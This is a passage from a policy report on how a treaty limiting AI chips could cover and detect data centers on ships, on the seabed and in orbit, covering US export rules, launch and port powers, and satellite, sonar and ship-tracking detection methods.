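Even the broadest scope clause does not bind a state that stays out of the treaty, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. If such a state registered a data center ship or satellite, the law of the sea would require safety checks on the ship and space law would require a short entry in the UN register for the satellite, but neither would require a count of AI chips.

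The UN Security Council could impose obligations on states outside the treaty, because its binding decisions apply to all UN members. In Resolution 1540 (2004), it required every state, including those outside the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to control materials for those weapons. It could require similar controls on AI chips, but any of its five permanent members could veto the resolution.

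Without such a resolution, a state that declared nothing would break no rule. Other governments could not take countermeasures against it, because international law allows those only in response to a breach. But they could still use their ordinary powers over their own territory, companies and citizens. A data center at sea or in orbit needs chips, transport to its site and a data link, and often repairs and insurance. Some of these will probably come from states that have joined the treaty.

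### Is launching a chip an export?

The United States has the most power over the supply of chips. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every foreign AI project for which they had chip information. US export controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most of these controls. The first exclusion in BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* is launching a "payload, or other item into space." Without that exclusion, a launch would seem to count as an export, because BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* covers taking an item out of the United States "in any manner." The State Department's arms export rules contain the same exclusion, according to eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*.

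A company with AI chips in Florida can therefore launch them from there without an export license. Shipping them to French Guiana for launch is an export, but launching them from there is not a reexport. BIS could not easily change this alone, because the exclusion is also in a statute. Ground Based Space Matters' *ITAR and the FAA’s Exclusive Licensing Jurisdiction* (2020) quotes the provision, under which a payload does not become an export "because of the launch".

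A later transfer of the satellite can be an export. The rule applies when a person in the United States transfers a satellite's registration, control or ownership, and it depends on who receives it:

| Type of satellite | The transfer is an export if the recipient is in, or a national of |
|---|---|
| Services, assembles or supplies other spacecraft | Any other country |
| Any other satellite under the Commerce Department's rules | A country in Group D:5 |

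Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A computing satellite would normally be in the second row, so selling it to a Chinese company would be an export. Selling it to a company in Kenya, as in one of the earlier test cases, would not be.

*Introduction to U.S. Export Controls for the Commercial Space Industry*, a 2017 guide by the U.S. Department of Commerce and FAA, describes the transfer of any satellite to a foreign person as an export, but it combines the Commerce and State Department rules in one definition. The Commerce Department's own regulation is narrower. A lease of the chips would probably not count as an export, because the operator would keep control of the satellite.

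The United States may soon relax its space export rules further. Proposals from 2024 would ease trade for space agencies, space tourism and research, but they were still not final in February 2026 (Mannino and Perry, 2026, *U.S. space export controls*). According to CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, a new US space policy sets a 120-day deadline for updated rules.

### Chips on the high seas

There is no similar exclusion for ships. If a company tows a floating data center from a port in Washington State to the high seas, it takes the chips out of the United States, and that is an export even if nobody buys them.

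It is less clear whether the company needs a license. That depends partly on the destination, and the definition of an export does not assign one to a ship that stays on the high seas. BIS could treat the ship's flag country as the destination, but an owner could then choose the flag of a country to which exports need no license. If BIS used the country of the owner's headquarters instead, the flag would not matter, but an American company might need no license. The definition does cover goods that pass through one country on the way to another, but a drifting node may never arrive in any country.

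BIS could avoid the problem by basing the requirement on who uses the chips, as it did in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license, wherever the chips are going, if it knows they are for a data center that will provide significant computing to companies based in Group D:5 or Macau, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there.

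The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100-equivalent counts as 15,840 units (990 × 16), so the threshold is about 760 H100-equivalents, 47 times the threshold in the MIRI draft. Eleven or twelve 100 kW satellites would reach it, as would about six of Panthalassa's planned Ocean-4 nodes. Data centers that work together over digital links count as one, so an operator could not avoid the rule just by spreading the chips over several ships.

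The new rule probably applies to an American ship that leaves port to serve Chinese customers. It may not apply to a satellite launched from Florida for the same customers, because the rule covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and a launch is none of these. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) amends the part of the regulations that contains the launch exclusion, but its summary does not mention a change to that exclusion. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centers "in third countries". Companies could use orbit in the same way, although it is not a country. Commenters can raise this possible gap with BIS until January 19, 2027.

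Under the same rule, if a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department will consider import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and lowering the country's status in the export control system. A treaty's members could put similar pressure on a flag state outside the treaty that sheltered undeclared data centers.

But export controls serve the policy of the government that runs them, and that policy can change quickly. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against selling certain chips to China with case-by-case review. The November rule then tightened other parts of the system. A treaty that relied on American licenses would depend on decisions other parties could not control.

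### Bills on chip location and remote use

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to check the chips' location. The options include inspections, statements from the company and a signal from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do it.

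In early December 2026 the bill was still a proposal, one of three chip bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defense bill. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of such measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). China had already protested in July (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

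The bill would not cover many of the chips sent into orbit or out to sea. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which covers chips exported, reexported or transferred "to or within a foreign country". That wording would leave out chips launched from Florida, because a launch is not an export. It might also leave out chips towed to the high seas, because the high seas are not a foreign country. Congress could fix both problems by adding the words "or to any place outside the territory of a state".

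Locating a chip by its signals would also be less precise at sea. One method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a server in a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 1 millisecond shows that the chip is no more than 150 km away. If a node uses a satellite 500 km up, the message and the reply must each travel at least 1,000 km, which takes at least 6.7 milliseconds in total. At best, the test could then show that the node was within about 1,000 km of the server, and an EEZ is only 370 km wide. But the test could still show that chips sold for use in Oregon were no longer there.

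Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, has passed the House of Representatives. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, it would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet. This would suit data centers in orbit better than the existing rules do, because BIS could regulate a Chinese customer's use of an American satellite even though nobody had exported the satellite.

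### Launch licenses

A state that hosts a launch can refuse it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches from American soil and launches by American companies abroad, and it licensed the rockets that Sea Launch fired from its platform in the Pacific. The FAA can block a payload that would endanger national security or American foreign policy interests, so it has a legal basis for stopping a satellite whose owner refuses to declare it.

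Once the satellite is in orbit, the launch state loses this power. But the owner of a large constellation regularly needs more launches to replace old satellites. A launch state could refuse to launch the replacements if it learned that the owner had hidden chips on earlier satellites.

A state with its own rockets can launch a data center without anyone else's permission, but few such states could launch a large cluster. India's most powerful rocket can carry at most about 10 tonnes to low orbit. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would weigh about 60 tonnes by the earlier estimate, so India would need at least six flights to launch it. That is about as many flights as India makes in a typical year with all its rockets. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need at least 600 flights.

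### Radio links and ground stations

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, coordinates satellite frequencies. Under its rules, a private operator needs a license from a government before it transmits, and each country decides which ground stations may operate on its territory. A party to an AI treaty could refuse to license a ground station that communicated with undeclared satellites.

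The ITU itself cannot enforce these rules. In 2023 its Radio Regulations Board upheld Iran's complaint that people were using Starlink there without permission, but the ITU could not switch the terminals off. Its rules also apply only to frequencies below 3,000 gigahertz, so they do not cover lasers. An operator could send its data by laser to a ground station in a friendly country, or pass it through another company's satellites.

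For now, the other company would often be SpaceX. Panthalassa's nodes use Starlink, so the US government could order SpaceX to cut them off even if they flew the flag of a country outside the treaty. The owner could look for another satellite network, but the few that cover the open ocean also need licenses from governments.

Cutting the data link would hurt inference more than training. A ship could load its training data in port, train a model without a connection and carry the result home on a few disks. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at 2 bytes per parameter.

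### Ports, cables and insurance

A state can set conditions for entry to its ports and refuse ships that do not meet them, except in emergencies. The Port State Measures Agreement of 2009 requires its parties to deny the use of their ports to a ship they find has fished illegally, even if the ship's flag state has not joined the agreement. An AI treaty could require the same for ships that carry undeclared data centers.

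How much this would achieve depends on how often the ship needs a port. A ship that ran 10,000 H100-equivalents on diesel would need about 15 MW. At roughly 0.2 kg of fuel per kilowatt-hour, it would burn about 70 tonnes a day and need regular deliveries, which another ship could make. A wave-powered node needs no fuel and could stay at sea until its servers needed replacing, perhaps for several years, so one friendly port with a crane would be enough.

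Submarine cables give a party less power over non-parties. A state can refuse to let a cable come ashore, and in the United States the FCC can revoke a landing license on security grounds. But the cable from a data center in a non-party's waters would usually land in that same country. Other states could cut the data center off only by disconnecting the whole country, and few would do that to stop one facility. They could also hinder such a project by refusing to let their companies lay the cable or build the capsule, because only a limited number of countries have the ships and shipyards for this work.

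Insurance has given governments some power over foreign ships. A group of 12 mutual insurers, many based in Britain and other Western countries, covers about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage against claims by third parties. Since December 2022, the G7 countries have barred their companies from insuring ships that carry Russian oil sold above a set price. Many owners responded by using older ships with obscure insurers. A data center ship that rarely entered port might sail with no insurance. In space, the US government requires insurance for a launch, but an operator can leave its satellite uninsured once it is in orbit.

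### Owners, operators and staff

Under the nationality principle, the United States could order an American company to report the chips on its foreign-registered ship, and punish the managers at home if they refused. It could also forbid its citizens from working on an undeclared data center. It did something similar in October 2022, when it restricted Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China.

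Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how far this principle would extend American authority over data centers abroad. In 2024, they used an AI search tool to look for projects in 193 countries, ran ordinary searches where it found nothing clear, and checked all the data by hand. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, with a total reported value of $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

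| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | About 0% |
| Domestic, in other countries | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | About 0% | About 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The researchers added this to the estimated 54% of the world's computing capacity that is in the United States. If American companies run 48% of the remaining 46%, the US government could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the total:

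0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The same calculation gives 80% for AI data centers. Both figures are rough. They could be too low because they count every project without a known operator as not American, although American companies account for about 75% of the investment whose operator is known. They could also be too high because China publishes little about its data centers, few of which probably have American operators.

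The study does not cover ships or satellites, and its data end in 2024, before most of the current orbital projects began. But the principle does not depend on location, so it would also apply to SpaceX, Starcloud, Google, Blue Origin and Panthalassa, all American companies.

Owners can weaken this link by setting up a foreign company. In the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, the International Court of Justice held that a company's state of incorporation, not its shareholders' state, can bring claims on its behalf. A state can still regulate the parent company at home, and BIS's November rule takes into account where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered for a similar reason. But if the owners, managers and staff all live in countries outside the treaty, the nationality principle gives the treaty's members no power over them.

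### Non-parties in orbit and at sea

A state outside the treaty can help an operator more easily at sea than in orbit, because so many more states can provide what a ship needs:

| What the operator needs | In orbit | At sea |
|---|---|---|
| A state to register it | A launching state | Any state, including a landlocked one |
| A way to get there | A rocket, which about a dozen states can launch | A port, which about 150 coastal states could provide |
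| Large-scale transport | Mainly the United States, and perhaps China | Ordinary tugs and cargo ships |
| New chips | Another launch | A port visit or a supply ship |
| US export rules | A launch is not an export | Leaving a US port with chips is an export |

In 2024, the United States and China made more than four-fifths of the world's attempts to reach orbit. If both joined a treaty and refused to launch undeclared data centers, an operator would have trouble putting a large one in orbit, even if another state were willing to register it. The two countries could not do the same at sea, because even if they persuaded most flag states and ports to cooperate, an operator would need only one flag state and one port that refused. The operator would still need chips, so controls on chip sales matter more for ships than for satellites.

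These comparisons assume that the United States is a party. If it stayed out, a non-party would hold most of the powers described here. The parties would still have some influence over chips, because Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones and a Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print them. But they would have little say over an American satellite launched from Florida on an American rocket.

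## Detecting undeclared data centers at sea

A state that has a clear duty to declare an offshore data center may still not declare it if it expects nobody to notice. In September 2026, Teague and colleagues examined whether a government could escape a limit on AI training by putting servers on the seabed. They concluded that it could, but that hiding a data center on land would be easier.

Teague and colleagues use a reference case of a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents that trains a frontier model. It would need 150 to 200 MW, with the higher figure allowing for newer and denser chips. At 2 MW per capsule, the cluster would need 75 to 100 capsules on 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Nobody has independently verified a capsule that powerful, and the larger of Microsoft's Natick capsules used only 240 kW. At 1 MW per capsule, the cluster would need twice as many. Teague and colleagues call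 their calculations order-of-magnitude estimates, so they are more useful for comparing detection methods than for predicting what a particular sensor would find.

### What sensors can show while the servers run

A running cluster warms the water around it. Satellites can measure sea surface temperature, but existing commercial capsules lie about 35 m below the surface, where the temperature varies naturally by 0.3 to 0.5°C. Teague and colleagues expect that in most open coastal waters, the warming from even 200 MW would be too small to distinguish from this variation. Thermal images would be more useful for checking lakes and sheltered inlets. The team estimates that 150 MW would warm the surface there by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when the warm upper layer mixes little with the colder water below.

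Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 km, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and releases its water at the surface from a single point. Newer thermal satellites produce sharper images, with a resolution of 3.5 m compared with 100 m for Landsat-8. But HotSat-2, the example Teague and colleagues discuss, works in a part of the infrared spectrum unsuitable for measuring absolute sea temperature.

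Hydrophones, or underwater microphones, could pick up the hum of the cluster's transformers, which is at twice the frequency of the power supply (100 or 120 hertz). Teague and colleagues estimate the cluster's total sound at 127 to 147 decibels on the scale used under water, measured at 1 m. A single offshore wind turbine produces about 156. They assume that a hydrophone could detect the hum at 75 decibels, so the sound could lose between 52 and 72 decibels on the way. In shallow water, the loss over a distance of r meters is roughly

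loss = 15 × log₁₀(r)

which gives a range of about 3 to 60 km. They consider 5 to 20 km more realistic, because the formula understates the loss over long distances. A territorial sea is up to 22 km wide, so a monitor would probably have to place hydrophones inside it. The US Navy's SOSUS network can hear submarines from hundreds of kilometers away, but it relies on a deep layer of the ocean that carries sound unusually far.

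A hum would not prove that there was a data center, because wind farms, pumping stations and ships' generators all make sounds in the same narrow band. An analyst would have to check whether the source stayed in one place and whether the state had declared any installation there.

To check a suspected site, a monitor could send an uncrewed underwater vehicle with side-scan sonar, which produces an image of the seabed. The vehicle could cover the reference cluster's few hectares in a small number of passes. Searching a whole coast this way would be much less practical. At 3 knots, a vehicle imaging a strip 200 m wide would cover about 1.1 square kilometers an hour, so it would need more than two years to survey the territorial sea along 1,000 km of coastline.

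Teague and colleagues think an AI treaty would need to explicitly provide for intrusive checks like these. They add that a state would attract suspicion if it rejected shared hydrophone networks or regular surveys. Refusal alone would be weak evidence, because the same equipment could track the state's submarines, so its navy might object even if the state had no data center to hide.

### Shipyards, cable ships and the shore

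Imaging satellites cannot see a capsule 35 m down, because sunlight fades too quickly in seawater for ordinary cameras and radar gets almost no echo from a submerged object. But satellites can see the ships and shipyards needed to put the capsule there, so Teague and colleagues consider construction the best time to look.

About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables that an underwater data center needs. They belong to a few known companies and normally broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system that helps ships avoid collisions. If a cable ship stopped broadcasting, a monitor could look for it with satellite radar, which governments already use to enforce sanctions and fishing rules.

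The capsules are steel pressure vessels. Between 14 and 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 shipyards could make the capsules. Analysts already use satellite images to estimate how fast naval shipyards work, so they might notice an order for 75 to 100 steel cylinders. But a monitor may have to watch more than 30 yards, because a capsule at 35 m has to withstand much less pressure than a submarine. Teague and colleagues acknowledge that the number of suitable yards could also grow if companies began to mass-produce capsules.

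These signs last only while the work is under way, so monitors might miss a cable laid before the treaty's checks began. Old satellite images and ship-tracking records could help them find such a cable. They might also miss a cable if laying it looked like an ordinary commercial job.

The power supply on shore would stay visible for longer. Scher and colleagues note that even public satellite images show the transmission lines to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to recognize a substation by its transformers and steel frames, although some substations in hot countries are indoors. A large coastal substation with no obvious customer nearby would give a monitor a reason to survey the water beyond it.

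### How often would somebody have to repair it?

AI training clusters break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Teague and colleagues regard these frequent breakdowns as the most serious obstacle to training under water. Common repairs include reconnecting an optical transceiver (the part that turns electrical signals into light) and cleaning dust off a fiber, and nobody can do either inside a sealed capsule. A state could install a lot of spare equipment, but that would be expensive and slow. If it raised capsules for repair instead, ships would have to keep returning to the same place, where satellites could see them.

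*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) supports the point about hands-on repairs. It describes an AI system that finds faulty parts in Google's AI machines. The system has reduced downtime by 16–18%, but a technician still carries out the repair. Many faults disappear when the technician removes a part and reconnects it.

However, people have to step in less often than training is interrupted. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own account of the training run, reports that only three problems in the 54 days required significant manual intervention. Automation handled the rest, and the cluster spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Technicians presumably had to repair some machines later, but the training did not have to wait for them.

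Software can now handle failures in larger clusters too. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) expect a failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of that size. Restarting the whole cluster takes up to 10 minutes, which would leave 44% of the time for training. Their method restarts only the group of chips that contains the fault while the others continue, which raises the share to 80%.

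None of this repairs a broken server, so a sealed capsule's usefulness depends on how quickly broken servers add up. Meta attributed about 78% of the Llama 3 interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. If each of those had permanently disabled a server with eight chips, the cluster would have lost about 327 of its 2,048 servers, or 16%, in under two months. The real loss would be smaller, because some faults are temporary and some servers fail more than once. Microsoft's second Natick capsule, which had no GPUs, had a much lower failure rate of under 1%. Neither figure comes from AI chips under water, so the obstacle could be much smaller than Teague and colleagues suggest. In that case, underwater training would be more practical, and monitors would have fewer chances to find it because fewer repair ships would visit.

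### Would it be easier to hide on land?

Teague and colleagues think a government that wanted to hide a large cluster would more likely put it underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building. Staff could repair the machines there, and deliveries and workers would attract less attention than a fleet of cable ships and crane barges. An underwater cluster might be harder to find once it was running, but they expect the difficulty of hiding its construction to outweigh that advantage. Their judgment is plausible, but they do not estimate what the sites on land would cost or how likely they are to be detected.

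It is less reassuring for smaller clusters, where failures are rarer. The table scales the Llama 3 rate in proportion to the number of chips and assumes 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent:

| H100-equivalents | 2 MW capsules | Expected interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1, mostly empty | 1 every 3 weeks |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 every 2 days |
| 10,000 | 8 | 5 a day |
| 100,000 | 75 | 47 a day |

(The 18-minute interval that Salpekar and colleagues give for 100,000 GPUs would mean about 80 a day.)

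A cluster of 1,000 would fit in one capsule, which would not stand out in a shipyard's output. But a cluster that small is also hard to find on land. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a test of software that looks for data centers in satellite images. The software recognized every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that. The sea would probably still be less attractive for a small cluster, because land is cheaper and easier to reach, but a monitor could not count on finding the cluster in either place.

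Maintenance is also less of an obstacle for inference. If a model fits on one server, a failure there does not stop the others, and the operator can move that server's work elsewhere. Wen and colleagues note that large inference jobs can also leave many machines idle when one fails, so the advantage is greatest for models that need few chips. The study's conclusion is therefore weaker for a treaty that counts all AI chips, as the MIRI draft does, than for one that limits only large training runs.

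Better hardware could reduce the need for repairs as well. Teague and colleagues argue that a less corrosive atmosphere, such as the nitrogen in Natick's capsule, would not prevent failures in optical connections. A newer design called co-packaged optics builds these connections into the same package as the chip. According to *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026), Meta found that such links ran about five times longer between failures than the usual plug-in links. But if the optical part fails, nobody can replace it separately.

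This would help only slightly, because network switches and cables caused 5.3% of interruptions in the more recent Meta training run that Salpekar and colleagues describe, which used about 32,000 GPUs. Making all the switches and cables five times as reliable would have prevented about 4% of interruptions. Faults in the GPUs' memory caused the largest share, 22.9%, so that memory would have to become more reliable before sealed training clusters were much easier to run.

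### Ships and platforms on the surface

Teague and colleagues leave out facilities that are not fully submerged. Satellites can photograph a barge or platform directly, so the difficulty is recognizing it as a data center among tens of thousands of other vessels and structures.

Ship tracking is the cheapest way to start looking. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., 2026) reports that international rules require the Automatic Identification System (AIS) on passenger ships and on vessels above 300 gross tons. Each AIS message contains the ship's identity, position, speed and course. Rules for other craft vary by country, and it is unclear how they would apply to a barge without an engine or a floating node without a crew.

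A ship can report a false position without hiding anything, because AIS relies on GPS and somebody on shore can broadcast false GPS signals that mislead every ship in the area. Raymaker and colleagues looked for impossible movements in data from more than 367,000 vessels between November 2024 and February 2025. They found 31 areas with persistent anomalies, and strong evidence of such interference in at least 22 of them. Before suspecting a ship, a monitor would have to check whether the reported positions of nearby ships showed the same kind of error.

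Radar satellites can find ships that do not broadcast their positions, including at night and through clouds. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) compared radar images of coastal waters from 2017 to 2021 with records from AIS, the system ships use to broadcast their positions. Their method detected more than 90% of vessels at least 50 m long. Between 21% and 30% of the activity by transport and energy vessels was missing from public tracking, partly because satellites receive AIS poorly in some busy areas. They also mapped about 28,000 fixed structures and sorted them into oil, wind and other. A data center on a platform would probably appear on such a map, but without a label identifying it as a data center.

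The study covered only a little over 15% of the ocean. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022) showed that the same method can detect fishing boats farther out. North of Madagascar, vessels that were not broadcasting accounted for about 35% of the longline fishing activity. Panthalassa's nodes could be harder to see than their length suggests, because they float upright and are probably mostly under water.

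Satellites can also pick up ships' radio signals, and *Pairing AIS with RF* (2026) studies how to match these with AIS reports. A data center that communicates by satellite sends such signals too. Its network provider would know more, because a company like SpaceX has to know roughly where a Starlink terminal is to serve it, and can measure how much data the terminal sends. A government with authority over the provider could ask for those records, but they would be of little use for detecting a ship that trained a model without a connection.

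A vessel's power supply may be the best clue to what it is doing. On land, cooling towers and chillers most clearly distinguish a data center from other buildings, but a vessel cooled by seawater may not need them. It still needs electricity, and a diesel ship with 10,000 H100-equivalents would burn about 70 tonnes of fuel a day, as calculated earlier, producing exhaust that contains nitrogen dioxide. *Anomalous NO2 emitting ship detection with TROPOMI satellite data and machine learning* (2023) cites research in which a satellite instrument distinguished the plumes of individual large ships. A strong plume from a stationary ship would be worth investigating, although a drilling ship holding its position with thrusters could produce one too.

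A barge that takes power from shore has no such plume, but its cable leads to a substation that officials can find on site or in satellite images. Wave-powered nodes have neither a plume nor a cable to shore, so a monitor would have to rely on radar, radio signals and records of where companies build them.

Even good screening would leave many ships to check. Paolo and colleagues detected an average of about 63,300 vessels at any moment, more than 30,000 of which were not fishing boats. If a combination of these methods wrongly flagged only 1% of those, that would still be over 300 ships.

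### What only boarding could show

A satellite image might show that a barge has large generators and a data link, but it cannot show what is inside. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that satellite cameras cannot see GPUs indoors, and considers the cameras suitable only for broad estimates of a data center's capacity. A barge with 15 MW of generators could hold 10,000 H100-equivalents, ordinary web servers or cryptocurrency-mining machines.

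Power sets a rough upper limit on the number of chips, such as the earlier estimate of 1,500 H100-equivalents for Highlander's present site off Shanghai. To count the chips, inspectors would have to go aboard, open the racks and compare serial numbers with the declaration. To learn which models the chips had trained, they would also need logs or monitoring equipment on the machines. Inspectors could open a capsule on the seabed only after someone raised it and the operator interrupted its work.

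Naval ships are especially hard to inspect, even apart from their legal immunity. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors at a military site could learn secrets unrelated to AI, and they suggest that one solution is to ban AI data centers at sensitive military facilities. A treaty could extend that ban to warships, but other parties would still have trouble checking compliance.

Some evidence does not depend on where the chips are. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, such as national intelligence, whistleblower programs and staff interviews. They caution that the success of these methods depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A large project at sea would involve shipyard workers and ships' crews as well as engineers, so more people might report it.

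Investigators could also use sales records to estimate the maximum size of a hidden cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It estimates that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. That is still ten times the number of chips in the reference case, so the records cannot yet rule out a large hidden cluster on land or at sea.

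## Detecting and inspecting data centers in orbit

A state that wanted to leave an orbital data center off its declaration could try to hide the satellite or just what it does. A satellite large enough to exceed the MIRI threshold would be hard to hide. Hiding its use is easier, as the Russian satellite Kosmos 2553 shows. Other governments can track it, but *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) reports that there is still much speculation about whether Russia is using it to develop a nuclear weapon for space.

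### Hiding a satellite

Missile-warning satellites can detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after liftoff. Operators then use radars and telescopes to look for whatever the rocket has left in orbit. The U.S. Space Force fact sheet *18th Space Defense Squadron* describes the unit that detects launches and runs a worldwide network of such sensors. Once analysts have enough observations to calculate an object's orbit, they add the object to a catalogue and keep its entry updated.

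On November 2, 2026, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) reported that surveillance networks regularly track about 47,360 objects. About 19,610 satellites were in orbit, and 15,800 of them still worked. ESA also estimates that there are 68,450 objects larger than 10 cm, so the networks' catalogues must lack at least 21,000 of those. Most of the missing objects are presumably fragments of old rockets and satellites. A satellite with solar panels many meters long would be much easier to find.

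No single government controls all of this information. For its annual report on the space environment, ESA (2026) combines American and Russian catalogues. It also lists "asserted" objects, which no network has reported but must exist, such as a rocket stage that fell back to Earth before anyone could track it. ESA leaves out objects that move too unpredictably for analysts to match one observation with the next, unless it knows from another source that they exist.

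Tracking is weakest just after a launch and after a satellite changes its orbit. *Identifying 2 S-band cubesats from a 64-satellite swarm within 5 hours* (Svitak), written when the US Air Force did this work, says that when one rocket releases dozens of small satellites, it can take days or weeks to work out which is which. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, 2026) says that unannounced maneuvers and secret military satellites remain a major challenge. In June 2026 a Chinese spaceplane released an object whose size and purpose are not publicly known (Stellarski, 2026, *China's Shenlong Spaceplane Releases Mystery Object*), but a private company noticed the release.

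Most governments would have to rely on others for tracking data. Only a handful of countries have advanced tracking systems, according to *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026), a summary of an expert meeting that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy helped to organize. Private companies also sell tracking data, but Ars Technica's *The military’s squad of satellite trackers is now routinely going on alert* reports that most are American or from allied countries and publish only what they learn about Chinese and Russian satellites. China might therefore doubt that these companies would report an undeclared American data center.

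Amateur astronomers could fill part of this gap. According to Marcy, current Starlink satellites, which have about 105 square meters of solar panels, are just too faint to see with the naked eye. A small telescope should therefore be enough. Sunlit data centers in dawn-dusk orbits at an altitude of 500 km can be above an observer's horizon for up to 90 minutes after sunset and again before sunrise.

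Small clusters are harder to hide in orbit than on land. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents that fits in a 12-meter container and has no distinctive cooling equipment. On land, it could be in any of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers or at any of millions of businesses that use a similar amount of power. In orbit, the same cluster would need about 440 square meters of solar panels, and a monitor would have only 15,800 working satellites to consider.

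### What solar panels and heat reveal

A satellite's solar panels limit how much computing it can do. Sunlight near the Earth carries about 1,361 watts per square meter, and Marcy assumes that panels turn 25% of it into electricity, or about 340 watts per square meter. The 16 H100-equivalents at the MIRI threshold need about 24 kW, so the area they require is

24,000 ÷ (1,361 × 0.25) ≈ 70 square meters

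The panels would need to cover 60 square meters if they produced 400 watts per square meter, as Van Berkel assumes, and about 135 square meters in Turyshev's design, which allows for aging panels and other losses.

A monitor would work in the other direction. Ground radars and cameras on other satellites can measure the panels, and the area gives an upper limit on the number of chips. The limit depends on how efficient the chips are. The last column of the table assumes 0.5 kW per H100-equivalent, which is roughly what van Berkel's figures for a modern rack imply:

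| Panel area | Maximum power | H100-equivalents at 1.5 kW | H100-equivalents at 0.5 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 square meters | 24 kW | 16 | 48 |
| 105 square meters (Starlink) | 36 kW | 24 | 71 |
| 294 square meters | 100 kW | 67 | 200 |
| 15 square kilometers | 5 GW | 3.3 million | 10 million |

The last row shows a data center of the size Marcy considers, with a square of panels about 4 km on each side. It would look nearly as large as the Moon and be brighter than any star, so nobody could leave it off a declaration without others noticing.

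The Starlink satellites in the table are a bigger problem for a monitor, because an ordinary internet satellite has enough panels to power a cluster above the MIRI threshold. Together, the panels on the 7,852 Starlink satellites in Huber's study could power at most about 187,000 H100-equivalents. There is no reason to think these satellites carry such clusters, and they need much of their power for radio, but a monitor could not rule it out by measuring their panels.

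The limit applies to average power, because a satellite can charge a battery and then use the energy in a burst. A burst would let a cluster run faster for a few minutes but would not increase the total computation it could do in a month. A satellite with a nuclear reactor would not need large solar panels, but it would still have to get rid of its heat.

Measuring that heat would give an estimate of the power in use, which may be well below what the panels could supply. An infrared sensor could do this if it could measure the temperature and size of the radiators. Radiating 24 kW at 370 K, the temperature in the earlier radiator example, requires about 23 square meters of surface.

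Neither measurement shows what the power is used for. Radar and communications satellites also have large panels and produce a lot of heat, but they emit some of their power as radio waves, which other satellites and ground receivers can detect. A satellite with a large power supply and little radio output would therefore deserve a closer look, although it might be running an electric thruster or processing images instead of training a model. An operator could also put AI chips on a working communications satellite, whose radio signals would seem to explain the large panels.

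### No right to visit a satellite

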